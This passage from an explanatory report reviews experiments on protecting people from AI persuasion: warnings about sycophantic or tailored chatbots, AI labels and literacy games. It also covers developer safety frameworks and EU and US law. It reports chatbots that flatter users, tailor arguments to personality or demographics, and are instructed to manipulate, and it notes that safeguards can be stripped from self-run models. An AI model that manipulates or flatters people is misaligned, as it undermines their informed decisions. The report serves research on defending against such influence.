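The warnings may have blocked more than 48% of the actual persuasion. The models usually argued against people's starting opinions, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, even if no one has argued with them. That drift would count as persuasion in every group, but a warning can't prevent it.

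Other warnings have done much less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't detectably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. Perhaps flattery is harder to resist than argument because people want to believe it.

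### Warnings about tailoring

Few of these experiments involved tailored arguments, but Carrella and colleagues used them in three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people. They showed each participant 15 political advertisements from Facebook. Ten matched the participant's openness to experience, and five of those ten came with a pop-up. In the later studies, the pop-up said that the advertisement seemed to use a style tailored to appeal to the participant, probably because of microtargeting.

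On a 5-point scale, people rated the matching advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others. The pop-up lowered these ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. People only rated the advertisements, so the pop-up's effect on beliefs and clicks is unknown.

People can learn to recognise targeting. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) asked people to reflect on their own personality before looking at advertisements. This made them up to 26 percentage points better at identifying the ones aimed at them. But the researchers didn't test whether this reflection also made those advertisements less persuasive.

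### Training people to resist

Fan and colleagues tested a more active form of AI-literacy training. Participants spent about 15 minutes playing a game in which they acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated good answers, and chose the reply that would earn the higher reward. Some of the material covered manipulation and emotional appeals. The control group watched a video instead.

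All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that tailored its replies to their demographic traits. It asked them to donate to Save the Children, asked for money without a good cause, or steered them toward a particular hotel. The game reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. If the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded half of the participants, it would instead persuade about 37%.

The result is only just statistically significant, and the true reduction in odds could be as small as 4% or as large as 65%. It is unclear why the game worked, because it raised people's scores on an AI-literacy questionnaire but those scores didn't predict who resisted. The researchers also didn't check whether the effect lasted.

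### Do people reject accurate arguments too?

A protection that makes people resist every argument can do harm when most of the arguments are accurate. Suppose an accurate argument moves people 10 points toward the truth and a false one moves them 10 points away from it. If eight of every ten arguments are accurate, people move an average of 6 points toward the truth, and a warning that halves the effect of every argument reduces that gain to 3. If only three in ten are accurate, people move an average of 4 points away from the truth, and the same warning reduces that loss to 2. Such a warning is more useful before a conversation with a stranger's campaign bot than before one with a reliable medical adviser.

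The clearest evidence of this problem comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The study recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on one of six subjects, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

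Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. This stronger message reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely gave up their original view fell from 34% to 22%. People also wrote more and argued back more, so they weren't simply ignoring the chatbot. A general notice that AI can be biased, with no direction given, had no effect.

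Economists can be wrong, so resisting their consensus isn't always a mistake. But the result suggests perceived bias is poor protection. A politician who dislikes an accurate correction could weaken it by telling supporters the chatbot is on the other side.

Fan and colleagues found signs of the same problem. Their game seemed to reduce donations to Save the Children as well as payments to a chatbot that had no good cause, and they acknowledge that it may build general resistance. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 compared with $61). The players may have become more discerning, but the money was imaginary and the groups were small.

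Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's statement of intent seemed to weaken persuasion on all 60 issues. They didn't check the chatbot's claims, but models with that prompt usually make more accurate claims than inaccurate ones, so people probably discounted a lot of accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether their warning also makes accurate corrections less persuasive.

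AI labels don't seem to have this drawback. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in their messages, and people who saw the AI label found the messages just as accurate and persuasive as those who saw no label. But if a label doesn't change how people judge a message, it won't protect them from false ones.

A better test would randomly give people accurate or misleading arguments, with or without a warning. A useful warning would weaken the misleading arguments much more than the accurate ones.

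### What developers do

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have taken different approaches. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

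Google DeepMind tests for this with human participants, as it describes in a March post (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a model, which may or may not be explicitly instructed to manipulate them. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They look at efficacy, meaning whether the model changes people's minds, and propensity, meaning how often it tries to manipulate them. Propensity matters because a model that often tries to manipulate people is a concern even if it usually fails.

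The post calls the threshold exploratory. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes it under misuse risks, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates that version to April 2026 and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability. The threshold concerns severe harm, so it would probably not cover a company that uses a model to mislead customers about heat pumps.

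OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks. The April 2025 version removed it, leaving biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures including its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A ban can stop a campaign that OpenAI catches, but it doesn't set a level of persuasiveness at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

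Neither company's policy applies to other developers' openly available models, which a campaign can run on its own computers. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest technical protections, such as prompts that tell a model not to manipulate and software that detects manipulative text, but a campaign that runs its own model can leave these out.

### European law

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a draft of the ban, and the final version kept its main conditions, all of which must apply:

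- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
- it distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision
- it causes them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made
- this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't list personality traits such as anxiety.

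If the lie about exploding boilers led the retired woman to spend her savings on a heat pump, the ban might well apply. The letter that left out insulation is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that the omission seriously weakened her judgement. The ban probably doesn't cover small changes in opinion, even if such changes among millions of people could decide an election.

Since August 2026, the Act has also required developers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to follow this rule, and it had no effect on persuasion. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A political party that checks its AI-written leaflets may therefore not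 have to label them.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data for targeting, it must also tell recipients the main criteria and the logic behind them.

For online political advertisements, the regulation limits the targeting itself. An advertiser can use only data that it collected from the person, and only if the person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It can't build profiles using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions, even with consent. This would rule out at least four of the ten facts in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment (ethnicity, religion, party and ideology). A campaign could still use age, gender, education, occupation and location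 if the person agreed.

The advertising regulation's limits on targeting don't apply to printed letters or commercial advertisements, although general data protection law does. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues wrote in 2018 that enforcement of that law was often lacking. The regulation also doesn't govern chatbots, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. If a voter tells a chatbot about her religion, the chatbot could use this in its next reply without breaking those limits.

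### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of either EU law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but its authority doesn't extend to candidates' arguments for votes. The Constitution also strongly protects political speech, which makes broad limits on persuasion hard to pass. Phone calls are an exception. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them.

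Some states have gone further, and these laws were in force in 2026:

- **California's bot law**, in force since 2019, bans the use of online bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
- **California's companion chatbot law**, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human.
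- **Texas's AI law**, also in force since January 2026, bans AI systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

The California laws mainly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but disclosure made almost no difference to persuasion in the experiments. The Texas law covers extreme cases but not ordinary political or commercial manipulation. An American campaign can therefore buy data about a voter, infer what she fears, and use that fear to win her vote through a chatbot that discloses it is an AI.
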